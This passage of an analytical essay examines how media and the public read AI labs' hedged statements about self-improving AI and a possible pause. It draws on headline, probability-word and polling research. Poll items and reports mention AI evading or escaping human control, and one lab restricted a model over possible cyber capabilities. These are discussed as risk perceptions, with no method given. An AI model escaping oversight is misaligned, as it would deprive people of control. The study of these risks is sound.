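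ControlAI also published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI, and several commenters disagreed with it. One pointed out that ControlAI had quoted only two sentences of a post that explains its position, and the competitive pressures behind it, in considerable detail. Another supplied the rest of Clark's answer on CNN, in which he wished for a brake pedal and wondered what would happen if companies could "take our foot off the gas". This commenter also noted that Anthropic had committed to holding discussions about coordination and publishing the results, but conceded that this was much weaker than a commitment to pause.

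A third commenter defended the position itself, arguing that wanting the option of a pause later is "very different" from wanting a pause now, and that neither position is unclear just because people confuse them. Someone who expects AI to turn out well if developers take precautions could consistently want the ability to pause without wanting to use it yet, just as a driver wants brakes. Someone who expects catastrophe on the current path will find the same position evasive. The commenter's point is that people can disagree this way because they differ on how dangerous AI is, without Anthropic misleading anyone.

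The replies interpret the passage more convincingly, but ControlAI makes a strong case that it commits Anthropic to little. Anthropic stated clearly what a pause would require, but it only predicted that it would pause ("we expect that we would"), and that prediction depended on verification systems that didn't exist. The post sets no deadline for building them and doesn't specify what should trigger a pause or who should decide.

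ControlAI gives too little evidence for the word "deliberately." A calculating company would be likely to make statements that please different audiences, but so would people who sincerely believe that AI is both valuable and dangerous. The denial to Business Insider counts slightly against the accusation, since a company that wanted worried readers to think it had called for a pause would have had little reason to correct them.

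### Headlines that outlast the article

Many commentators repeated the headline version even though they had read at least some of the post. The campaign group PauseAI titled its piece *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* and quoted the sentence about having the option directly beneath. People who reject the warnings also repeated the headline version. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) mocks predictions of AI catastrophe and describes Anthropic as renewing a call for a pause that campaigners first made in 2023.

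Academics and columnists also wrote that Anthropic had called for a pause. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, described a call for a "worldwide pause", even though the same commentary carefully reports the company's hedges about self-improvement. On 16 June, Tham (2026) told Straits Times readers in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* that the company had called for a global pause. A day later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) added a warning that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI) within two years, a forecast that isn't in Anthropic's post.

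Some of these writers may have decided that a company which praises slowdowns and explains how to arrange one is effectively calling for one. That reading is loose but not absurd. Experiments suggest another explanation, that a headline can affect how people understand and remember an article even when they read all of it.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested how misleading headlines affect readers in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), using Australian students. Each article stayed the same while its headline varied, and the misleading headlines emphasised a secondary point without being false. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the past decade, under a headline about either the rise or the fall. Participants remembered a figure better when it matched the headline. But the headline didn't distort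 their reasoning, and they tended to predict that burglaries would fall the next year whichever one they had seen.

Opinion articles gave a more worrying result. One article quoted an expert who thought genetically modified food was safe and a member of the public who worried about it. Participants who saw a headline about possible health risks predicted more harm to public health than those who saw a headline about safety, although both groups had read the same expert's opinion. Ecker and colleagues think that a headline steers people toward one interpretation as they read, and that people then find it hard to revise their first impression.

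News about the pause probably falls between these two kinds of article. Anthropic's proposal is a matter of fact, and readers who saw its conditions stated clearly might correct for the headline, as the burglary readers did. But readers can only predict whether Anthropic will actually stop, and the headline may influence that prediction more. The experiments tested small groups of students soon after they read the articles, so they can't show whether the effect lasted for weeks. Nobody seems to have tested the headlines about Anthropic.

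Reading more of an article seems to weaken the headline's influence. In a 1953 experiment, Percy Tannenbaum gave students a newspaper report of a murder trial with a headline that hinted at guilt, at innocence or at neither. The headline affected whether students thought the defendant was guilty, but less so among those who had read more of the report.

### Sharing without reading

Many people never open the article, so they miss the conditions in its fourth or sixth paragraph. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links that people had shared between 2017 and 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who hadn't clicked on the link first. People did this more often with politically extreme links and with links that matched their own politics.

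The figure doesn't mean that three quarters of people share news unread. Facebook could count only clicks on its own platform, so someone who had read the article elsewhere would count as not having clicked. The data also covered only widely shared links, and sharing habits may have changed since 2020. But even if the true proportion were half as large, many people would be passing on headlines without knowing what the article said.

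The Washington Post gave an earlier finding on this subject a misleading headline. In 2016 Maksym Gabielkov and colleagues estimated that 59% of the news links they studied on Twitter received no clicks. The Post's headline began "6 in 10 of you will share this link without reading it", but the researchers had counted links, not people, and couldn't tell whether the person who posted a link had read the article.

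Even if people don't click on a story, they often see a short description with the headline, because social media sites can display one that the publisher supplies. For the June stories, these descriptions differed as much as the headlines did. CNA's headline had no conditions, but its description explained that companies in several countries would all have to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify. The Irish Times used its description to warn that slowing down alone could backfire. ABC7 repeated the call for a "global freeze" and added that the most powerful models "are showing they could escape human control". TheJournal.ie, which ran the same AFP story as CNA, used its description to quote an Anthropic co-founder, who had spoken the month before about finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling".

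## Whether hedges and caveats reach readers, and what they cost

News outlets dropped the conditions Anthropic had attached to a pause. The labs also qualify their claims about what AI can do now and what it will do next, in four main ways:

- **A possibility word.** Full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", Anthropic wrote in June.
- **A numerical forecast.** In May, Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without any human involvement at "60%+" by the end of 2028.
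- **A limitation of a measure.** Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity.
- **A statement about a danger threshold.** The company writes either that a model hasn't reached the threshold or that it can't rule this out. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", and its safety policy sets a threshold at two.

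These statements differ in how informative they are. Events can count against a forecast with a date, and someone with Anthropic's data could check how much the code figure overstates productivity. A claim that something "could" happen is less informative because almost no evidence can count against it.

### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers thirteen sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

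Some participants saw the official range printed beside each word. Their median estimate was 90% for "very likely" and 17% for "very unlikely", compared with 86% and 33% among participants who didn't see the ranges. The share of answers outside the official ranges was also lower, at 41% compared with 53%.

The result for "very unlikely" is the more troubling one for AI risk. If a lab calls a catastrophe very unlikely, meaning less than one chance in ten, half its readers might think the chance is one in three or higher. The real gap may be smaller, because one of the three sentences with this phrase contained a double negative that could have confused people. But the general pattern is solid. In a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, people in every sample read the IPCC's words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty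 in the IPCC reports*). Both warnings and reassurances therefore sound weaker than intended.

Budescu partly blames the panel, which defines the two extreme phrases much more narrowly than people ordinarily do. He and his colleagues also tried definitions based on how people use the words, which matched readers' interpretations about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official definitions. No definition would suit everyone, though. As *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains, one person may consistently read "likely" as at least 50% and another as at least 75%.

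Numbers also help readers more when they appear right beside the probability phrase they define. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and measured how far each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The overlap was 32% with no numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up, raised it only to about 40%. Fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it, and reading a caveat in a footnote requires the same extra step.

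"Could" isn't on any of these official scales. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that the IPCC still uses it for possibilities whose probability it hasn't estimated. In experiments from 2013, Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers use "can" for outcomes at the extreme end of a range, while listeners tend to think those outcomes are probable. If "could" works the same way, many readers will take Anthropic's sentence as a forecast.

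The timing in that sentence is just as vague. A reader who thinks most institutions are never prepared could consider it true at any date. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before attaching a probability word to it, because otherwise readers can disagree about both what the event is and how likely it is.

Anthropic wrote "not inevitable" just before "could come sooner", and that phrase commits it to even less, because an event with a 99% chance of happening isn't inevitable. Teigen cites a study in which people took the similar phrase "not certain" to mean probabilities from 5% to 70%. Such phrases mostly convey which outcome to focus on. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening and "not certain" to it not happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind.

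### Clark's forecast

Clark (2026) avoided much of this trouble in *Automating AI Research*, an essay in his newsletter. He wrote of "a likely chance (60%+)", pairing the word with a number as Budescu recommends. He didn't expect the event in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a model behind the frontier might come within a year or two. He warned that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to judge the trend across many of them. He also included contrary evidence, such as a test of fine-tuning small models on which the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions that human researchers had trained scored 51%.

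The essay's first sentence has none of this care. It reads "AI systems are about to start building themselves."

The forecast also contains a second hedge. Clark put a 60% chance on a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor autonomously. If such a system had an even chance of succeeding, the forecast would imply only a 30% chance of a successor built without human help.

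Axios left out "could plausibly" and reported a 60%+ chance of a model fully training its successor. Clark, who made the original claim, also left the phrase out within a week, so it would be unfair to blame Axios. In the interview, he said it was "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so completely autonomously.

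The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* made a smaller change, turning "60%+" into "roughly 60 percent". The original wording allows for a chance of 80%, which the new wording rules out.

The Decoder also reported that Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027. With probabilities for two dates, a reader can work out how the forecast should change over time, which isn't possible with "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If Clark meant the end of 2027, and that date passes without such a system, the chance of getting one during 2028 should be (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 43%.

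Even so, a single 60% forecast can't be proved wrong. If the event he forecast hasn't happened by 2029, Clark can point out that he gave that outcome up to a 40% chance. Only a long record of forecasts would show whether the things he calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

### Thresholds not reached, or not ruled out

A company's statement that it hasn't reached a threshold means little unless the reader knows where the threshold is, and the labs have set theirs at different levels. Anthropic's is AI doubling the rate of progress. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set its "High" level at AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year had a level for AI that had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. If AI made a lab's progress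 1.8 times as fast, the lab would be below Anthropic's threshold and arguably above Google DeepMind's.

A lab that says "we can't rule it out" is describing its evidence rather than the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making biological or similar weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. By the following winter, Anthropic was warning in its system cards that it was also getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, partly because they did so well on the tests.

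Tests of this kind provide clear evidence only when the model fails. The lab picks tasks that any dangerous model could do, so a model that can't do them probably isn't dangerous in that way, but a model that can do them might still be harmless. Suppose the lab puts the probability of danger at 10% before the test, and 40% of harmless models would pass. A pass raises the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. If the test has become so easy that 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it to only 11%, but the lab would use the same words to describe either result.

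Intelligence agencies know this problem well. Teigen repeats Barnes's list of phrases too vague to be useful, which includes "it cannot be ruled out." From 2004 to 2011, Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit print scores such as "1/10" beside its probability words. Wintle and colleagues report that his analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but got used to the practice.

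A company's actions can show readers how seriously it takes a possible risk when its hedged wording does not. In August, OpenAI said it had "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model "may have" critical cyber capabilities. It then restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the drop, so this set OpenAI back less than it might seem.

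### What qualifications cost

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one, everybody read an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

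Across the four experiments, expressing uncertainty about a number as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a very small drop. Expressing it in words lowered trust by 0.55 standard deviations. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 with words. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because it didn't make people think the number was any less certain.

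The researchers then ran a version on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) used statistics about COVID-19 and had over 10,000 participants. A range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number but didn't affect their trust in the source.

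I don't think a fall in trust in the number should simply count as a cost.

Readers should trust a figure less when they learn that it may be very inaccurate, which is presumably why Anthropic attached a caveat to its eightfold figure. But a vague caveat makes readers trust the figure less without helping them judge how much less to trust it. Giving a range doesn't fully solve this. In one of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and people thought the number was about equally uncertain each time, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with.

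Admitting limitations can make a source more credible. In a 2008 experiment on news about cancer research, Jakob Jensen found that readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story included limitations stated by the scientists who had done the study. Limitations stated by outside scientists didn't have the same benefit. An AI lab that criticises its own figures may therefore gain more credibility than it loses.

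Lewis Bott and colleagues reported in 2019 that caveats in science news made readers more cautious about the findings without making them less interested in the story. Caveats don't seem to deter journalists either. When Sumner and colleagues pooled their university and journal samples, 63% of press releases with a caveat about cause and effect made the news, compared with 47% of those without one. Such caveats appeared in 46% of news stories when the press release had one and in 10% when it didn't. These are correlations. Only about one press release in seven had such a caveat, so journalists might start ignoring them if they became routine.

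The kind of uncertainty matters too. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had positive effects or none, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects. That is a problem for news about self-improving AI, where the same article will often include a lab's careful range and two experts who disagree. Most of this research also concerns official statistics and health, and readers may be more suspicious of a company with something to sell.

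### Which qualifications survived

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and a news story by The Next Web treat the same qualifications in Anthropic's June post differently.

| Qualification | Place in Anthropic's post | The Decoder | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-improvement hasn't arrived | Introduction | Kept | Kept |
| It "could" come sooner than institutions are ready for | Introduction | Kept | Kept, as "might" |
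| It isn't inevitable | Introduction | Dropped | Dropped |
| Eight times the code overstates productivity | Main text | Kept | Dropped |
| The fourfold survey estimate is probably too high | Main text and footnote | Kept | Dropped |
| The next-step test used moments when researchers had gone wrong | Main text | Kept | Dropped |
| The 52-fold figure isn't a real-world training speed-up | Footnote | Dropped | Didn't report the figure |

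Both outlets kept "could" and dropped "not inevitable", probably because "could come sooner" is both a hedge and the warning that makes the story newsworthy, while "not inevitable" only weakens the story. But both described Anthropic's scenario in which progress stalls, so their readers had some reason to doubt that self-improvement was certain.

The Next Web called the productivity gains "stark" and gave the eightfold and fourfold figures without mentioning Anthropic's doubts about either. It did write that staff had "estimated" the fourfold gain, but judging by van der Bles and colleagues' results, that word alone probably makes little difference.

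The Decoder left out a footnote's warning about the 52-fold figure, perhaps for space. Its reporter had evidently read the footnotes, because the article took the 90% in its headline from one and its mention of METR's research from another.

A restriction may be more likely to reach readers if it is part of a definition. Help Net Security kept the phrase "under human direction" in its first paragraph on OpenAI's AI research intern, where cutting it would have meant rewriting the definition.

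With the two stories about Clark's forecast, that makes five stories from four outlets, far too few to estimate how often news stories keep hedges. They show that a careful caveat can reach readers intact, but whether a reader sees it depends heavily on which site they visit.

### Hedging for opposed audiences

ControlAI accused Anthropic of being vague so that worried readers and investors would each hear what they wanted. Journalists have raised milder versions of the charge. Axios called Anthropic's research agenda partly "a positioning play", and The Next Web asked whether the June post was principled transparency or strategic positioning. Clark answered in the Axios interview that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", both the risks and the abundance.

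In separate posts over one weekend in September, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, combined the two accounts in a single headline, along with Pachocki's hope that the industry would slow down.

Vague words can please readers with opposing views, whether or not the writer intends it. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that people interpreted the IPCC's probability words differently depending on their ideology and their views on climate change. Adding numbers beside the words improved understanding regardless of those views. So a company that writes "could" instead of giving a probability leaves readers more room to interpret its claim according to their existing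 opinions.

People can also be vague for innocent reasons. Teigen describes doctors who soften the news by saying a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often realise this, and readers who suspect a lab of softening its warnings in the same way may take its "could" to mean "probably".

The best evidence that the caveats are sincere is that many of them make the company's own figures less impressive. If Anthropic cared only about investors, it had no need to cast doubt on its eightfold figure. This isn't conclusive, since Jensen's result suggests that such candour can benefit a company. The best evidence against sincerity is the August risk report. Anthropic's uncertainty was real, but it left its private estimate of just under two out of the public version and published a vaguer hedge instead.

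Readers can judge a hedge by whether it specifies what would change the claim, even though they can't inspect the company's motives. The footnote on the 52-fold figure does this well because it explains what the result depends on and which comparisons to make instead. "Not yet by a factor of 2" also gives the threshold at which it would stop being true, although outsiders can't see the measurements. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop if it finds an "unacceptable safety risk" does this badly because it doesn't describe what would be unacceptable.

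Readers can't tell from "could come sooner" alone what evidence would weaken the forecast, but Anthropic partly made up for this later in the post. It listed things that might stall progress, such as diminishing returns to scale or shortages of chips and energy, and wrote that it had "not yet seen that curve bend". A reader who sees the company's capability measures flatten will know that the forecast has weakened.

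The test identifies uninformative hedges but doesn't show whether a hedge is honest. A company could pass it by naming a condition that it knows nobody can check. Some honest hedges will fail because nobody knows what evidence would settle the matter. For example, Anthropic called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can give AI the judgement to choose its own research problems, and that may have been the most accurate description possible.

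## What general readers conclude about risk

Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2026, but none of them seems to have mentioned recursive self-improvement (RSI) or asked about AI that builds the next AI. Readers have to infer what the public believes about RSI from answers to broader questions, such as whether AI is developing too fast or could escape human control.

Asking people directly about recursive self-improvement (RSI) might not help much yet. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that when they asked people in Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion. Many people who have never heard of RSI would probably answer a question about it too, based on little more than the question's wording.

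### Polls on slowing AI down

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said so (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's figure for February was almost the same, at 63% (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

The Pew and AP-NORC polls differ more on the answers other than "too fast". In Pew's poll, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% chose "not sure". In AP-NORC's, 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", which leaves almost nobody unsure (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People without a firm view may choose "about right" or "too slow" when they can't easily say they don't know. Some people may also have changed their minds in the seven months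 between the polls.

Answers to questions about what to do are much less stable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of that month.

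| Poll | Choice offered | Support for a ban, pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful systems, or require safety and security standards | 21% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
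| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety and slowing down | 30% (another 47% chose slowing down) |

The first two results come from the same survey, so a different sample or a change in the news can't explain the drop of 42 percentage points. Campaigners on either side could accurately cite voter support for a ban, as 63% or as 21%. The institute also asked about banning local data centres, wording the ban identically each time. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when it included safeguards.

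Support for some kind of oversight is steadier, at 59% to 78% across the eight ways the institute asked about it. The wording probably raised the highest figures. The mandatory standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity. The institute also recruited from panels that people volunteer to join, whereas AP-NORC uses a panel based on random selection.

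Poll wording matters just as much for the fear most closely related to self-improving AI, that AI might do harm without anyone telling it to. In a September poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, only 33% chose autonomous AI agents, while 52% chose people using AI to do harm. The same person could easily give both answers, by worrying about AI acting on its own but worrying more about people misusing it.

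### Opinion before and after the labs' posts

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast rose by only one percentage point between the Pew and AP-NORC polls. In that time, Anthropic published its June post, OpenAI announced its research intern, and the heads of several labs called for a slowdown. If the labs' accounts had a large effect on the public, opinion on the pace of AI might have shifted more.

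The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. In the first survey, 65% thought the government had done too little about AI, compared with 68% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Many people wanted to slow AI down well before the labs began publishing these accounts. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred a slowdown.

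Worry about extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If a lab's post had alarmed readers in general, both figures should have risen. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and people may be influenced more by politicians they trust than by anything the labs publish. But liberals and conservatives also get their news from different places, so they may not have seen the same accounts of the labs' work.

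### Understanding, risk, worry and policy

Someone who reads that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research could respond in several ways that studies often merge:

- Understanding is what the reader thinks the sentence means, including who approves Claude's work.
- Estimated risk is how likely the reader thinks some harm is, such as people losing control of AI.
- Worry is how much that possibility troubles the reader.
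- Policy support is what the reader wants a government or company to do.

Some news coverage of the Politico poll reported people's estimates of risk as fear. Politico had asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". These add up to 63%, but only to 37% without "moderate". The Express Tribune kept to the question, reporting in its headline that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this majority as afraid, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described it as terrified.

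People's policy preferences also don't always match how much risk they see. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw the risk but didn't choose the pause. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 30% chose to stop development until someone could evaluate its safety, so at least 43% were concerned but didn't choose to stop. These answers can be consistent, since a person might think that a pause would fail or would let China take the lead. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably want very strict rules.

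Some survey questions can't distinguish between the different conclusions people draw about risk. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should make sure it is addressed, 84% of respondents agreed. But people who take the risk seriously and don't trust Congress with it had no good answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, uses separate seven-point scales for risk, predictability and the need for regulation, but its risk scale runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". People who expect both enormous benefits and enormous dangers therefore end up in the middle, next to people who expect neither.

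Pollsters measure understanding less than any other outcome. One exception is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. In a separate analysis of that survey, the institute reports that people who scored higher on knowledge of what current AI can do were more likely to support strong regulation. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced had views closer to those of low scorers. The institute campaigns for such regulation, and a correlation doesn't show that learning about AI changes people's views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), also a correlational study, links awareness of EU rules to interest in AI, and support for legal requirements to whether people think the existing rules go far enough. An account that teaches people what the labs are doing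 might therefore not change their views on regulation.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with. The results count against the argument, often made by critics of the labs, that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing.

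Experiments of this size should detect even a fairly small distraction effect. Two groups of 900, for example, give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The treatment is also realistic, because many people see only headlines about a lab's post.

Hoes made a limited claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems." People can add a worry without giving one up, but newspapers have limited space and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether catastrophic warnings distract institutions.

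Campaigners have drawn a different lesson from the same preference for present concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers had a practical interest in which message worked because they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which is harder than making people concerned.

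One barrier for general readers is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when each increase builds on the last. This matters more for self-improving AI than for most subjects. The AI Policy Institute cites measurements in which the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. If that continues for three years, the tasks become about 35 times as long. Someone who expects every increase to be the same size as the first would predict tasks only about six times as long. That reader could understand a lab's post and still expect far less progress than the lab does.

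A message can also change one opinion without clearly changing another. The severe-risk articles that Hou and colleagues used worsened people's view of AI's effect on society but didn't clearly change their opinions about losing control of AI.

The clearest evidence that correcting a misunderstanding may not change people's policy views comes from research on immigration. In survey experiments reported in 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told Americans the true size of the country's immigrant population. People who had overestimated it gave more accurate answers afterwards, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. If AI is similar, explaining that people still approve the work Claude "leads" would correct a mistake about Anthropic without changing readers' support for a pause. But AI may differ, because many people have barely begun to form an opinion about automated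 AI research, whereas opinions about immigration are old and firmly held.

### The Harvard event

The most striking evidence on how a message can change estimates of risk comes from a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares co-wrote the book the event was about and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

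Before and after, people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The real change was probably much smaller than the rise in the median from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these two figures are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. The median answer therefore moved up by one range, which could happen if someone's estimate rose from 59% to 61%. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose first and second answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

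Kestin and Soares calculate that this pattern is 3,734 times more likely if answers tended to rise than if they were equally likely to rise or fall. That is strong evidence that answers rose, but it isn't evidence that the arguments caused the rise, because there was no comparison group. People might have given higher answers because they had spent an hour among others who took the danger seriously, or because they could guess what the speaker hoped to see. Anonymous polling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some of the roughly 180 people in the room answered only one survey or neither, and people annoyed by the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second form.

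It would have been better to randomly assign half the audience to hear the talk first and the other half to hear something unrelated, then survey both groups. Even then, the results would apply only to people who chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard version was based on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may account for part of the gap. Governments might intervene, so the 70% isn't a forecast of what will happen.

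Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average rise was 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the 32 people who had heard a great deal. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it, but the group is too small for this to mean much. Newcomers may have raised their estimates more because they learned more or because they were easier to sway. Most people who see a headline about self-improving AI are also newcomers, but they spend a few seconds on it, while the study's participants spent an hour. The study also didn't check whether the changes lasted.

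### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have given people a lab's real account of automated AI research and measured what they concluded. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts rapid progress in AI. Another was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. But Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI before publishing the essay, so it isn't a lab's account, and the participants were experts rather than general readers.

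Much of what one can infer about the effect of the labs' wording therefore comes from research on other subjects:

| Inference about the labs' accounts | Subject of the research behind it |
|---|---|
| "Leads" gives some readers a wrong idea of how much people still do | Names of driver-assistance systems |
| "Fail 75%" leaves a worse impression than "complete 25%" | Minced beef and lung cancer treatment |
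| A misleading headline affects what people expect even after they read the article | Genetically modified food |
| Readers think a "very unlikely" catastrophe is more likely than the writer meant | Climate reports |
| Giving a range costs a figure little trust | Unemployment and COVID-19 statistics |

The inference about probability words is the safest of these inferences, because people presumably interpret "unlikely" the same way when the subject is AI. The inference about trust is the weakest, because official statisticians start with more credibility than AI companies do. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

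But distrust doesn't stop people from taking warnings seriously. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. A caveat might reassure the first group that a lab is being honest but seem like more marketing to the second. If so, the average effect would hide the fact that the two groups reacted in opposite ways.

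A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the introduction to Anthropic's June post, a news story about it or an unrelated article, and then ask separate questions about understanding, risk, worry and policy. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people for six groups of that size.

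## Why experts read the same text as a warning, a forecast or an advertisement

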